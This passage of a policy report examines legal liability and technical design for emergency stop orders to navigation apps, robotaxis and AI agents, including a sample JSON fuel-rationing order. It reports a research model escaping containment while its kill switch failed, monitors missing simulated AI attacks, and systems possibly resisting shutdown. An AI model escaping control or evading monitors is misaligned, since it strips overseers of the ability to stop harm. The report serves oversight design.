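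The court seems to have given the most weight to the burden on Google, which would have had to investigate every route for drunk drivers, dangerous wildlife, broken lighting and so on. An official closure removes most of that burden, because the agency has already investigated and names the road. Harm is also much more likely on a burning street than on an ordinary highway. The ruling therefore protects a platform that ignores a closure less than it first appears to.

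The comparison with a publisher may not hold either. Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) notes that courts have held makers of aeronautical charts liable for defects. Turn-by-turn directions are arguably closer to a pilot's chart than to an encyclopedia. Balasubramani adds in *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* that a company selling a GPS service might have fared worse than Google did.

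A lawsuit in California comes closer to a case of an ignored official warning. In October 2023, Google Maps routed Jason and Katharine Zoladz through Nyanga, a township on the way to Cape Town's airport, where robbers attacked them. They allege that American and South African officials had already warned Google about the route, according to The Star's *Lawsuit* (2024). Google answered that it doesn't control neighbourhoods and that advising against travel through large urban areas would profoundly affect those areas, Fin24 (2024) reported. That is a real objection to steering drivers around high-crime areas, which could cut off the people and shops there for years, but it hardly applies to an evacuation zone that lasts two days.

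Three weeks after the attack, Google had announced that it would route drivers around Nyanga. Its country director said that when the authorities identified a danger and told Google, "we take the lead from there". The couple's lawyers then presented this as close to an admission that Google was responsible, according to TopAuto's *Google Maps changes tune on plan to avoid dangerous areas*. California's evidence rules limit the use of later safety measures to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to take them. Even so, a company lawyer reading about the case might advise against promising to follow official warnings. No published ruling seems to have settled this case either.

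### Product liability, section 230 and the small print

An injured driver might avoid the argument about duty by claiming that the app is a defective product. In many states the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. But the app must count as a product, and Sanchez (2025), in *Are Apps Products?*, found that no American appeals court had directly decided whether consumer software does. Trial courts disagree. In one influential ruling, a federal court examined social media apps feature by feature and accepted some features, such as parental controls, as products. On that approach, the software that matches closures to roads might count as a product, but the closure information itself would not.

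Wasser (2023), in *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?*, writes that the question raised by Paxson's death is whether Google Maps is a product or a service. The answer matters less in North Carolina than elsewhere, because the state doesn't allow strict liability in product cases, so the family has to prove negligence either way.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the other likely defence. It says that an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2024). In 2019 a federal appeals court applied it to Google Maps, ruling that Google was not liable for placing fraudulent locksmiths on its map, because the locksmiths had supplied the misleading locations.

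But when an app sends a driver down a closed road, the driver's complaint is about a route that the platform calculated itself. The appeals court for the western states allowed a suit over Snapchat's speed filter, which three young people had allegedly used before a fatal crash, because the claim concerned the app's design, according to ABA Journal's *Maker of Snapchat can be sued for speed filter*. As EFF pointed out, losing section 230 protection only lets the case continue and doesn't make the company liable. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge likewise rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three social media cases to trial. Section 230 therefore seems to give little protection to a platform that ignored a closure, and more to one that faithfully passed on a false closure, since the agency supplied that information.

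Platforms also tell users to rely on their own judgement. Under Google Maps' terms, users follow its directions at their own risk. Waze advises drivers to use their best judgement whatever route it suggests, and adds that its data is only as good as what the authorities send. The point about data would be a weak defence if the county had sent the closure and Waze had failed to match it to a road. The terms bind only the people who accept them, not a firefighter hit by a misdirected driver. Many courts also won't enforce a waiver that covers gross negligence.

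Even a plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles must prove that faster action would have helped. In the Alder Canyon example, polling, processing and refresh took 7.5 minutes, so a driver who turned up the canyon five minutes after the county published the closure would have done so even if the platform had worked normally. To prove otherwise, the driver's lawyer would need the platform's own records.

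### Penalties for robotaxi companies and AI developers

A robotaxi company can't blame a driver's judgement, and California clearly requires it to instruct its fleet within two minutes. If it misses that deadline and a car blocks an ambulance, an injured patient could use the violation to argue that the company was negligent. California law presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law that was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

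A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose the licence, but California sets no penalty for the notice of noncompliance that police give a driverless car's company. The state Assembly's Transportation Committee found it unclear what the DMV may do with such a notice. The company has to forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the committee saw no clear way for them to check that the notice arrived. The DMV can still restrict the company's permit, which is probably what companies worry about.

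The AI Kill Switch Act provides for very large fines but little else. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the law, and up to $20 million a day for violating the part on emergency orders. The company would first get notice and a chance for a hearing. The Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith, its past violations and whether it reported the violation itself. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

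One day's fine of $20 million is about 15 days' revenue for the smallest company covered, which earns $500 million a year. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The largest AI companies probably earn more than that. They would have other reasons to obey, including a possible court order, but the fine alone might not be enough. Fines under the EU's AI Act instead scale with company size, up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, or 30 days of the American fine.

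The bill also forgives a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a late report, but if the shutdown mechanism fails during an emergency, the company could argue that the failure was a technical defect and that it had 30 days to fix it. Congress should probably exclude emergency orders from this clause.

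If a developer escapes liability, an injured person may sue other companies that helped provide the system. According to Tech Policy Press, the court in the Character.AI case in Florida let product claims proceed and held that Google could be liable as a component maker because its cloud infrastructure helped run the model. A cloud company that kept serving a model after a shutdown order might face a similar claim.

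### When the operator obeys a wrong order

The nearest precedent for harm done by faithfully following the government is *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). In 1973 a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was using a chart from the company Jeppesen. The chart accurately reproduced a landing procedure that the Federal Aviation Administration had designed badly. An appeals court nevertheless upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, partly because the company could have detected the error and had a way to ask for a correction.

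A navigation platform could face the same argument over the reversed Alder Canyon closure, because its software compares closures with traffic and it can phone the county. The platform would reply that Jeppesen had months to check a chart, while the platform had only minutes to check a closure during a fire. That reply seems good for the first hour but weaker by the third day, when the platform has had time to call.

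Customers of an AI company mostly have contract claims, and these usually fail. American contract law generally excuses a company that stops performing because it obeyed a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. A customer who paid in advance can probably get a refund for the days without service, but not compensation for lost profits. Many contracts also let the provider withdraw a service even without an order. In 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google's terms allowed it to end a free version of its office software that some people had used since 2006, as Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) describes. That case involved no government order, so an AI company obeying one should be in an even stronger position.

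The company would be harder to defend in two situations. First, the June 2026 order barred only foreign persons, so an American customer could say that it didn't stop Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic would answer that it had no way to tell its customers apart that evening. Second, if the order was a forgery, the company can't plead that it obeyed the government, and would have to show that it was reasonable to believe the order was real.

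The Kill Switch Act would not change any of this. It gives a company no immunity for obeying an order, and it provides no compensation to the company or its customers if the order was a mistake.

Mobile carriers are better protected, because Congress in effect offered them immunity in exchange for transmitting wireless alerts. Under the WARN Act of 2006, a carrier that chooses to transmit alerts and meets its obligations is not liable to its users for harm from sending an alert or failing to send one. The protection also covers its employees and suppliers. It bars claims only by users of the carrier's service, so a non-user hit by a driver who panicked at an alert could apparently still sue the carrier.

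### What each rule encourages

The earlier example of a three-day road closure, where one order in a hundred is false, shows how liability changes an operator's choice. The first row below gives the expected cost to the public of each choice, and the other rows give how much of it the operator pays.

| | Apply, never check | Phone first | Apply, then phone | Ignore the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
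| Cost to the public | $14,400 | $6,390 | $1,470 | $2,138,400 |
| Operator liable only for disobeying or delaying | $0 | $4,950 | $0 | $2,138,400 |
| Operator liable for every error once it joins a voluntary scheme | $14,400 | $6,390 | $1,470 | $0, by not joining |
| Operator immune if it applies the order, then phones | $14,400 | $6,390 | $0 | $0, by not joining |

An operator liable only for disobeying has no reason to check whether an order is genuine. It applies every order, including false ones, and leaves them in force for three days. The Kill Switch Act comes close to this rule, because defying an order can cost a company up to $20 million a day, while obeying a false one only loses it sales and angers some customers. Lost sales give the company a real incentive to check, more than a navigation platform has, but the company doesn't take its customers' losses into account.

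Liability for every error works well if the operator has to take part, since applying the order and then phoning is also its cheapest choice. It fails in a voluntary scheme, because operators can avoid that liability by staying out. American tort law already discourages volunteering. People usually have no duty to protect others, but someone who offers to do so can be liable for doing it carelessly if those others relied on the offer.

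Giving operators immunity if they properly check an order removes their reason to stay out, but it doesn't give them a reason to join, and checking by phone costs money. Requiring operators that stay out to tell their users, as carriers must, would give them a reason to join. For navigation platforms, combining immunity with this disclosure rule looks better than either a mandate or the present uncertainty.

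If the agency is immune for its decision and the operator is immune for following it, a resident trapped by a false road closure has nobody to sue. Congress dealt with a similar gap for childhood vaccines in 1986 by limiting suits against manufacturers and paying injured people from a fund. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine covers now finances that fund. A fund for mistaken emergency orders could work the same way. If the issuing authority had to pay into it after each mistake, officials would also have a financial reason to check an order before sending it.

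## What a channel for AI agents would need

A compensation fund for mistaken orders would pay out less often if each order stopped only what it had to. On a map, an authority can close as little as one segment of road. With an AI agent, it has many more places to intervene, because a purchase the agent makes passes through a user's account, a shop's website, the agent's own software, a model, a network and a data center. The authority could stop the purchase at any of these points, with very different side effects.

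People seem to rarely stop harmful AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that stayed in the analysis. That may overstate the problem, since an incident that somebody stops early is less likely to make the news. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly technical ability for agents, and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms.

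A hypothetical flood illustrates the technical ability that would be needed. The flood closes the terminal that supplies fuel to four counties. Thousands of people tell their agents to get fuel for cars and generators, and some agents order hundreds of gallons from every distributor that delivers. The state's emergency office wants to stop the bulk orders for 12 hours without affecting anything else.

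### Where an order could take effect

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's research center CSET, describe switches at many levels, from the hardware to the software that lets an agent act. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has already built the switch and is willing to use it.

| Where | Who controls it | How fast | What else stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
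| One account | The agent's operator, or a shop where the agent logs in | Seconds, once somebody knows which account | The user's other errands |
| One tool or type of action | The operator, a shop or a payment company | Minutes | Legitimate actions that look the same |
| The software that runs the agent | The company that sells the agent | Minutes | Every task of every user of that agent |
| The model's programming interface | The model provider, and clouds that resell the model | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model |
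| A network | Internet providers and cloud companies | Minutes for one address, much longer for many providers | Other services at the same addresses |
| A data center | The company that runs the building | Minutes to hours | Unrelated customers in the building |

The fuel order should restrict a type of action rather than particular accounts or a whole model. The office doesn't have a list of the people whose agents are buying fuel, so it wouldn't know which accounts to block. Blocking them would also stop those agents from booking a hotel away from the flood. Cutting off the model would end the bulk orders, but it might also disable the software a hospital uses to order diesel.

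Measures at a deeper level can still be narrow. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network company can block one address or many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building. They also warn that the company that controls a switch may not be the system's developer or owner. An authority therefore has to work out where the trouble comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call (it can collect phone numbers long before a disaster), and how to verify that the measure worked.

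Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a switch narrow enough to halt a single request, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It can also halt a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This suits a company whose own agent has gone wrong, but it would be less useful to the emergency office, which wants to stop one kind of purchase by agents that belong to thousands of different people.

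### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses: monitoring, cutting the agent's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, compelling network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the electricity. They put cutting the electricity last because it is the most disruptive and least precise option, though its appeal is that it needs no cooperation from the AI company.

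A hypothetical case illustrates how the earlier responses could fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over it or the machines it runs on.

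Officials who wanted to cut the power to an AI system would first have to find the building where it runs. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the huge data centers used for training. Existing law gives officials no quick way to cut the power, and going to court takes time. Forcing network companies to disconnect the building is hardly easier, because they would have to close every network connection into it, the connections belong to many private parties, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit.

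Even after a prompt and lawful power cut, a 12-hour order could expire before the machines stopped, because many data centers store enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or more. In the flooded counties, those generators would also burn the fuel the order was meant to save.

Colgan and colleagues think cutting power could be useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify and nobody can stop its software. In a civilisational emergency, they think officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Cutting power is the wrong tool for anything resembling the fuel order.

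A switch inside the hardware would at least work while a data center runs on its generators. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the links between chips among the controls a data center could have. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Manufacturers would have to build in such controls years in advance, and a chip still couldn't distinguish a fuel purchase from a hotel booking.

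### What operators can already stop

OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that tracks every research job that runs a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache, presumably because the stored copy of the permissions can be slightly out of date.

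Control Room covers internal research, not the agents that the public uses. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system, which already has procedures for taking models down and handling emergencies. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how long those procedures take, so it is unclear whether the company could stop every Dot from buying diesel in 35 seconds.

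The 35 seconds also start only once a person or software has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's September 20 incident shows how much time can pass around that decision. An internal research model got out of its restricted environment, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

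In August, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects teams that receive a highest-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was of that kind, the pause took about five times as long as allowed. OpenAI described Control Room several weeks later, so the 35-second figure may well be for a repaired system.

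Alarms can fail too. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI model. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks all ten times, and it never caught 20 of them. A capable system may also resist attempts to stop it, so operators shouldn't rely on any single alarm or switch.

If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the research jobs that depend on it get no more output until it recovers. An operator shouldn't copy this feature without thinking. In a laboratory it delays some work, but if the public's agents worked the same way, an outage at the operator during a flood would also stop an agent refilling a diabetic's prescription. For the fuel order, an agent that can't reach the operator's list of current orders could instead hold back large fuel purchases and carry on with the rest.

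### How an order could find the right agents

An operator that can recognise a bulk fuel purchase doesn't need a list of agents. Identifiers become useful when a seller wants to know whether its customer is an agent, or when one agent splits a job among several.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, much as an ID can identify a particular Boeing 747. It argues that IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect, for instance by making financial transactions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also want a way to link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, and they compare this link to a licence plate. The name of that person or company needn't be public. A fuel seller, for example, would see only the ID, but an authorised investigator could find out who was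 responsible.

The ID has to be traceable to a specific agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one company's domain, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. If a distributor complains that "agent 7731 at Operator B" is hoarding diesel, Operator B must be able to match that global name to a session on its own servers. Otherwise it won't know which of its agents is responsible.

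Agents can also start other agents to help them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each of these sub-agents its own ID and a verifiable link to its parent. If one agent starts five sub-agents and each buys 20 gallons, every purchase looks small, but the links show that a single user has bought 100 gallons.

Chan and colleagues describe a simpler option, a separate channel for agents' traffic to a website. A distributor with such a channel could close it for 12 hours and keep serving people. But the closure would stop only the agents that identify themselves, because those that pass for human customers would still get in.

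Chan and colleagues note that an ID is useful only if others recognise it, but an oversight layer (software that lets someone intervene in an agent's actions) helps even if few companies have one. An authority that wants something working by next year should therefore start with the operators' own software and add IDs later.

Congress may speed up the standards. According to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling agents. TechSpot reported in September that Amazon blocks Meta's shopping agent, so Amazon can evidently recognise it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who supports the bill, was therefore too sweeping when he said of agents that "nobody can see them or verify who built them", but a small fuel distributor without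 Amazon's engineers may be unable to recognise them.

### The fuel order in full

The order to the operators could look like this. The office, the counties and the proclamation are invented, and state officials probably could not give an AI company such an order today.

```json
{
  "id": "fuel-2027-0114-01",
  "status": "ACTUAL",
  "issuer": "State Emergency Office",
  "legal_basis": "Emergency Proclamation 7, section 4",
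  "action": "PURCHASE_BY_AGENT",
  "goods": ["GASOLINE", "DIESEL", "PROPANE"],
  "limit": "25 gallons per user, all sellers combined",
  "area": ["Alder", "Birch", "Calder", "Denby"],
  "area_test": "DELIVERY_OR_PICKUP_ADDRESS",
  "exceptions": ["HOSPITAL", "WATER_UTILITY", "EMERGENCY_SERVICE", "SHELTER"],
  "unfinished": "KEEP_CONFIRMED_ORDERS",
  "start": "2027-01-14T17:45:00-08:00",
  "expiry": "2027-01-15T05:45:00-08:00",
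  "signature": "(computed over all the fields above)"
}
```

The issuer and the legal basis matter more here than in a road closure, because an operator's lawyers will want to know what power the state is using to restrict the operator's customers. The status field shows whether an order is real or an exercise. The Hawaii missile alert showed that it is worth making this distinction in a form that software can read.

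The limit of twenty-five gallons replaces the word "bulk", which is too vague for software to apply. That is roughly a full tank for a car plus a night's electricity from a small generator. A personal agent can't prove at the time of purchase that it is buying for a hospital, so the office would have to give operators a list of exempt organisations beforehand and keep a phone line open for any missing from the list.

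Here is the order's path through the eight steps, starting when the terminal closes at 5:00 p.m. All the times are assumptions, but the first two are close to the detection and decision times in the Camp Fire.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Distributors tell the office that agents are emptying their stocks | 20 | 5:20 p.m. |
| Decide | The duty officer settles the limit, the area and the duration | 15 | 5:35 |
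| Write | The officer fills in a prepared template | 5 | 5:40 |
| Authenticate | A second officer approves, and the office signs; operators' software checks the signature on arrival | 3 | 5:43 |
| Deliver | The office sends the order to every registered operator and resends it until each one acknowledges it | 1 | 5:44 |
| Apply | Operators load the rule, and their software checks each purchase against it before payment | 1 | 5:45 |
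| Confirm | Operators report that the rule is live and how many purchases it has stopped | 5 | 5:50 |
| Lift | The order expires | 0 | 5:45 a.m. |

The limit takes effect 45 minutes after the terminal closes, and 35 of those minutes are spent noticing and deciding. As with a short road closure, operators can apply the order at once and phone the office afterwards. Applying the order takes one minute only if each operator already has a rule for fuel purchases and just has to switch it on. An operator that had to write and test a rule first might need longer than the order lasts.

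Forty-five minutes would be a decent result for a wildfire evacuation but may be too slow for agents. If each agent needs five minutes to compare distributors and place its orders, those that start when the terminal closes will have finished long before the office hears about it. The office could act sooner by agreeing on the limit in advance and tying it to an event. If the terminal reports its own closure within two minutes, the duty officer takes three to confirm the finished plan, and signing, delivering and applying it still takes five, the limit takes effect at 5:10. US stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which works because a share index is an unambiguous measure. A terminal might close for only an hour to repair a valve, so it seems wise to keep the officer's confirmation.

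### Where the order breaks

The operator often doesn't know whether a purchase falls inside the area the order covers, because the agent's server may be in another state, its user may be travelling, and the billing address may be years old. So the order goes by the address where the customer will receive or collect the fuel, which the agent must give the seller anyway. This works for home deliveries, but it misses prepaid fuel cards, which have no such address, and customers who collect 200 gallons just across the county line. Extending the area by one county on each side would catch some of the customers who cross the line, but it would also restrict people who have plenty of fuel.

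Bulk fuel purchases can be hard to recognise. An agent may be ordering a generator that comes with full cans, renewing a farm's monthly contract, or buying "item 40-118" from a wholesaler. Suppose agents make 40,000 purchases in the four counties during the 12 hours, of which 400 break the limit. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others would stop 380 bulk purchases and 792 permitted ones, so about two-thirds of the purchases it stopped would be permitted. If the operator checks only sellers that stock fuel, and they account for 4,000 of the purchases, the number of permitted purchases stopped falls to 72. The agent could also ask the user about doubtful cases instead of refusing them. Some users would lie, but they would then be breaking the order knowingly.

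Most agents involve several companies. A start-up may sell the agent, a second company provide the model, a third run both in its cloud and a fourth process the payment. If the office ordered all four to act, the model provider could comply only by cutting off the start-up altogether. The duty to act should fall on the company that can refuse one purchase and let the next one through, which here is usually the start-up. The others could get a copy of the order in case that company doesn't respond.

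The office must also know that the start-up exists. Suppose four large companies run 85% of the purchasing agents and 60 small ones run the rest. If the office has registered only the large companies, it misses 15% of the agents, and people who badly want fuel will soon find out which agents those are. The companies also can't see each other's sales, so a user with agents at three companies can buy 75 gallons without any of the companies noticing.

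If an agent runs on an open-weight model, there may be no central operator to send the order to. A contractor can download the model, run it on an office computer and let it buy diesel with the company's card. The contractor is then in effect the operator, and the state can reach contractors only as it reaches the public, by announcing a rule and punishing those who break it.

Sellers can still enforce a limit. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New Jersey rationed gasoline in 12 counties by letting drivers fill up only on odd or even dates, according to their licence plates. The rule applied at the pump, so it didn't matter who or what planned the trip. A 25-gallon limit at every distributor would likewise apply to people, ordinary agents and open-weight agents. But an agent could buy 25 gallons from each of eight distributors, and each distributor would see only its own sale, whereas an operator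 would see all eight.

For fuel, the state should probably limit sellers first and use the order to operators to catch purchases spread across several sellers. Only an open-weight agent that spreads its purchases would escape both. An order to operators is more useful where there is no seller to limit, such as when agents flood an emergency phone line with calls.

### Stopping halfway through a purchase

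When the order takes effect, some agents will be in the middle of a purchase. A safe stop leaves the task, and anyone who depends on it, in an acceptable state. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a "safe state", but Perez complains that laws rarely define the term. For the fuel order, the safe state changes from minute to minute.

| Where the purchase stands | What the agent should do |
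| --- | --- |
| Comparing prices | Stop, and tell the user about the limit |
| Fuel in the basket, nothing paid | Reduce the amount to the limit and ask the user |
| Payment sent, no reply from the seller | Find out whether the order went through before doing anything else |
| Order confirmed, fuel not delivered | Leave the order alone, and count it towards the limit |
| Fuel delivered | Nothing |

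If the operator freezes the agent in the middle case, the user may have paid $900 for diesel without knowing it. When the agent restarts the next morning with no record of a reply, it may buy the same diesel again. The agent should therefore be able to finish checking after it loses permission to buy, so the operator has to block payments rather than the whole agent. Perez uses chemical plants, which face a similar problem, as the example of a shutdown that has to follow a sequence.

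This order leaves confirmed purchases valid because cancelling them would create new problems, for example when a truck is already on the road. If the state needed that fuel back, it could turn to what Chan and colleagues call rollbacks, tools for voiding or undoing an agent's actions. A seller can reverse a payment fairly easily, but it can't recover diesel that has already gone into a generator.

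The fuel order may also be part of a larger task. An agent moving a family out of the flood might be booking a room, renting a van and ordering fuel for it. The family needs the room and the van even if the fuel order is blocked, so the agent should continue with both and mention that the van will have to stop for gas.

If several hundred agents have been waiting all night for permission to buy fuel, they will all buy at once when the order is lifted at 5:45 a.m., and the distributors may run out again by six. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo brought its robotaxis back in waves. Operators could likewise release waiting purchases at random over a few hours. They could also drop the purchases and let users ask again, since many will no longer want the fuel. The law gives operators little guidance. Perez examined 40 AI laws and other governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements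 in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

### Drills

OpenAI might have learned from a drill before September 20 that its automatic shutdown could fail. The emergency office and the operators could run a monthly drill for the fuel order, with the status field set to "EXERCISE". Each operator would keep a few test accounts with addresses in the four counties, and their agents would try to buy diesel from a dummy distributor. One test account would belong to a hospital and should get its fuel. Others would order a generator, a hotel room and 20 gallons of gasoline, and the rule should not affect those orders.

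Drills should measure the time from the signed order to the last bulk purchase that gets through, the number of legitimate purchases the rule stops, and the state in which it leaves half-finished purchases. Some should be held at night without warning. At least one a year should run for the full 12 hours to show what happens when the order expires.

Drills also teach people that they are allowed to use the switch. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, although anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An engineer on night duty at an AI company has a much harder choice, because stopping the wrong thing could cut off thousands of paying customers. An engineer who has used the switch a dozen times in drills, with the company's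 approval, is less likely to wait for a manager's permission.

The organisations that depend on agents need practice as well. McEachran advises them to plan for a shutdown. A water utility is exempt from the fuel order, but its agent could still stop working if an operator applied the order too broadly, and its pumps would need diesel that night. Its staff could practise once a year by switching the agent off and ordering diesel by phone.
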